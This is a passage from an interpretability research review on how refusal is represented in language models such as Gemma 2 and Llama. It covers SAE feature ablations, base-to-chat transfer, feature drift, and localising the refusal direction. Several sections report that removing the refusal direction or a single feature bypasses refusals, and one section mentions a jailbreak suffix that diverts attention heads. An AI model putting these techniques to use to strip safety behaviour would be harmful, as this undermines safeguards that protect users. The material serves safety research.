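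The effect was larger in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the word's logit fell by an average of 0.020 for the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 for the last quarter, which lowers the word's odds by about 2% and 23%. The correlation between layer depth and the size of the effect was 0.70 in this model and 0.81 in Gemma 2 9B.

Luo and colleagues had also found that ablating refusal-aligned features in Gemma 2 9B had stronger effects in later layers. Ablating ordinary word features in the same model shows a similar trend, so the pattern is weak evidence that refusal is concentrated there. Features close to the output may simply affect it more directly.

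Ablating features in the first quarter of the layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as ablating features in the last quarter. Much of this difference may be because early features have more layers after them to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

The results also varied between SAE suites. With Gemma Scope and with a set of community SAEs for Gemma models, at least 92% of layers had features whose ablation significantly changed what later layers predicted. With Llama Scope, only 31% of layers did in Llama-3.1-8B and 34% in a DeepSeek model based on Llama.

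The study describes the Llama Scope features as locally redundant because, for 96–98% of them, removing the feature did not push its word far down the same layer's ranking of likely words. But removing a feature that contributes little would have the same result, even if nothing took its place. The full-depth comparison also changes both the model and the SAE suite, because the researchers tested Gemma Scope only on Gemma models and Llama Scope only on Llama-based ones.

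Comparisons within one model give better evidence that SAE training matters. For 627 matched words in two Gemma models, features from the community SAEs affected later layers more than Gemma Scope features did. The activation function alone can't explain this difference. The community SAEs use a variant of TopK, and in a separate controlled test at one layer, TopK features were less necessary than JumpReLU features.

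The same problem affects comparisons of refusal in Gemma and Llama. Prakash and colleagues found far more distinct features in their pruned sets for Gemma than for Llama, but they used Gemma Scope for one model and Llama Scope for the other, so some of the difference may come from the SAEs.

### From the base model to the chat model

Researchers looking for refusal features often apply a base model's SAEs to its chat version. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this at a middle layer of three models. The base SAEs worked well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B. When the Mistral chat model's activations were replaced with reconstructions, the base SAE gave almost the same prediction loss as an SAE trained on the chat model itself.

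It failed in the first-generation Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights more than usual. The SAEs also reconstructed unusually large activations badly, so the researchers excluded them from most tests. These activations occurred on less than 1% of tokens, but many were at the very beginning of the text, where Prakash and colleagues later found much of the activity that followed their ablations. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, compared with the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch.

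Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, later tested six pairs of base and chat models, including Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs on the base models at three depths. Switching from general text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%.

Reconstruction can be good even when different features are active. The researchers looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that chat training makes existing features activate in new contexts. A label based on the base model's text may therefore describe a feature's old role.

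They used refusal in Gemma 2 2B as a case study. At layer 15, they chose the 64 features most strongly associated with harmful prompts in the chat model, and made a separate list for the base model. Only five features appeared in both lists. They then combined the decoder vectors of the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| Measure | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
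|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Harmful requests with safe replies after removal | About 10% | About 70% |
| Harmless requests refused after addition | About 50% | Below 5% |

Removing the approximation made from the chat model's features worked about as well as removing the true direction, even though the similarity between the two was only 0.51. This is good evidence that the features chosen in the chat model are more relevant to refusal there. The result doesn't show which of the 64 features the model uses, because the researchers combined them into one dense direction and removed it at every layer and token.

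The experiment also can't rule out features that appeared only during chat training, because the researchers trained the SAE on the base model and it has no dedicated feature for them. The 64 features left about 74% of the refusal direction unexplained. That 74% could come from many other features in the SAE or from something the SAE doesn't contain.

### The training text can change where refusal appears

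An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still represent refusal poorly. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) trained two SAEs at the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on general text from the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The settings were otherwise identical, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each.

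On chat data, the SAE trained on conversations explained 81% of the variance and the one trained on general text explained 75%. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, which a single feature from the conversation SAE approximated better than 32 features from the general-text SAE. Removing that one feature's direction throughout the model bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

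The SAE's training text alone could also determine whether a search points to the request or to the chat template. In the conversation SAE, the main refusal feature is active on the chat-template tokens after a harmful request. In the general-text SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction is often active on the harmful words themselves. The researchers think this feature represents harm in general, and suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for the SAE to learn a separate feature for them.

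The training text also mattered more than whether the SAE was trained on the base or chat model. An SAE trained on the base model with conversation data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with general text. These results come from one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model version and training text. They are consistent with Yeo and colleagues' finding that further training on chat data improved the reconstruction of Gemma's refusal direction.

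SAE training may also favour recurring words over more complex patterns. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how a sparsity penalty can do this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Suppose the penalty reduces the strength of every signal by 0.5 and sets anything below 0.5 to zero. A recurring word with strength 3 is reduced to 2.5. But if a behaviour's wording varies and its signal is spread over 900 directions, at about 0.1 in each, the penalty removes the signal completely.

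One study tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, inserting a few words associated with these features into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of them. Researchers could test harm features the same way, by inserting words such as "bomb" into harmless sentences and by rewriting harmful requests without their typical vocabulary.

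### How few features recur

Two SAEs trained on the same text can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

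By this standard, SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no close match in any of the other eight. SAEs overlapped less when they were larger or had more active features, and more when they were trained for longer. Older designs that penalise the sum of feature strengths were more consistent than TopK.

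Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One, for example, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a clear label is only weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature.

If a search found 20 refusal features and they recurred at the 30% rate, only about six would have close counterparts after retraining. The number could be higher or lower, because the main tests used SAEs trained on MLP outputs and did not cover refusal. Retraining might also divide the information in the other 14 among different features, in which case removing the whole set could have the same effect even if most individual features changed.

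Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. The shared seed probably made it easier for Balagansky and colleagues to match features between layers. It also slightly weakens the objection to reusing feature numbers across layers, because features with the same number may have started from similar weights.

### Neurons instead of SAE features

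In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that a model's own neurons, the hidden units of its MLPs, might be easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

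Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

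Using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid some of the problems with SAEs. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't depend on a random seed or separate training data, and they leave no reconstruction error. They also show more clearly where a computation happens. A feature in the residual stream at layer 15 may represent something that layer 6 added, whereas a neuron in layer 15 is computed there and adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Attribution patching works on neurons too, so researchers could repeat the existing searches with them.

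In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety-related tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. But a neuron, like an SAE feature, can steer a model without being part of the computation that normally produces the behaviour.

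Explanations may be long because many neurons are involved. In a Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer the model selected for a token. This raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

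Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires editing many neurons, and the same may be true of changing refusal. A search limited to neurons would also miss whatever attention adds directly to the residual stream. That could be a serious gap, because Arditi and colleagues traced much of the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to eight attention heads.

### Checking location without an SAE

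In their refusal control, Che and Li checked location without relying on SAE features. They edited the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B at one place, and then throughout the model.

| Edit to the refusal direction | Where | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Set to its average for refusals | Layer 15, last prompt token | +29 points |
| Set to its average for answers | Layer 15, last prompt token | −6 points |
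| Set to zero | Layer 15, last prompt token | −5 points |
| Removed | All layers and tokens | −45 points |

The direction can therefore cause refusal at the last prompt token in layer 15, but the model still refuses most of the same prompts when the direction is removed only there. Later layers may restore it from other tokens, or refusal may already have reached the output by another route. The whole-model edit removes the direction from all layers and tokens at once, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Removing the direction from every token at layer 15, and then from only the last token at every layer, would help tell them apart.

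The positive result agrees with the feature-based maps. LOCA's changes at layer 15 of the same model were also mostly at the post-instruction tokens. The features Yeo and colleagues selected clustered around that layer too, but LOCA provides more independent support because it didn't start from a refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix drew attention heads away from the request, which fits LOCA's shift from the user's text in early layers to the template in middle layers. But their finding comes from one suffix in a different model, so it supports the general route more than any particular layer.

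Small differences between the layer numbers in different studies may reflect only how the layers are numbered. Che and Li point out that one study's layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B is the same point in the residual stream as layer 14 in Gemma Scope. The study numbers that point by the layer that takes it as input, and Gemma Scope by the layer that outputs it.
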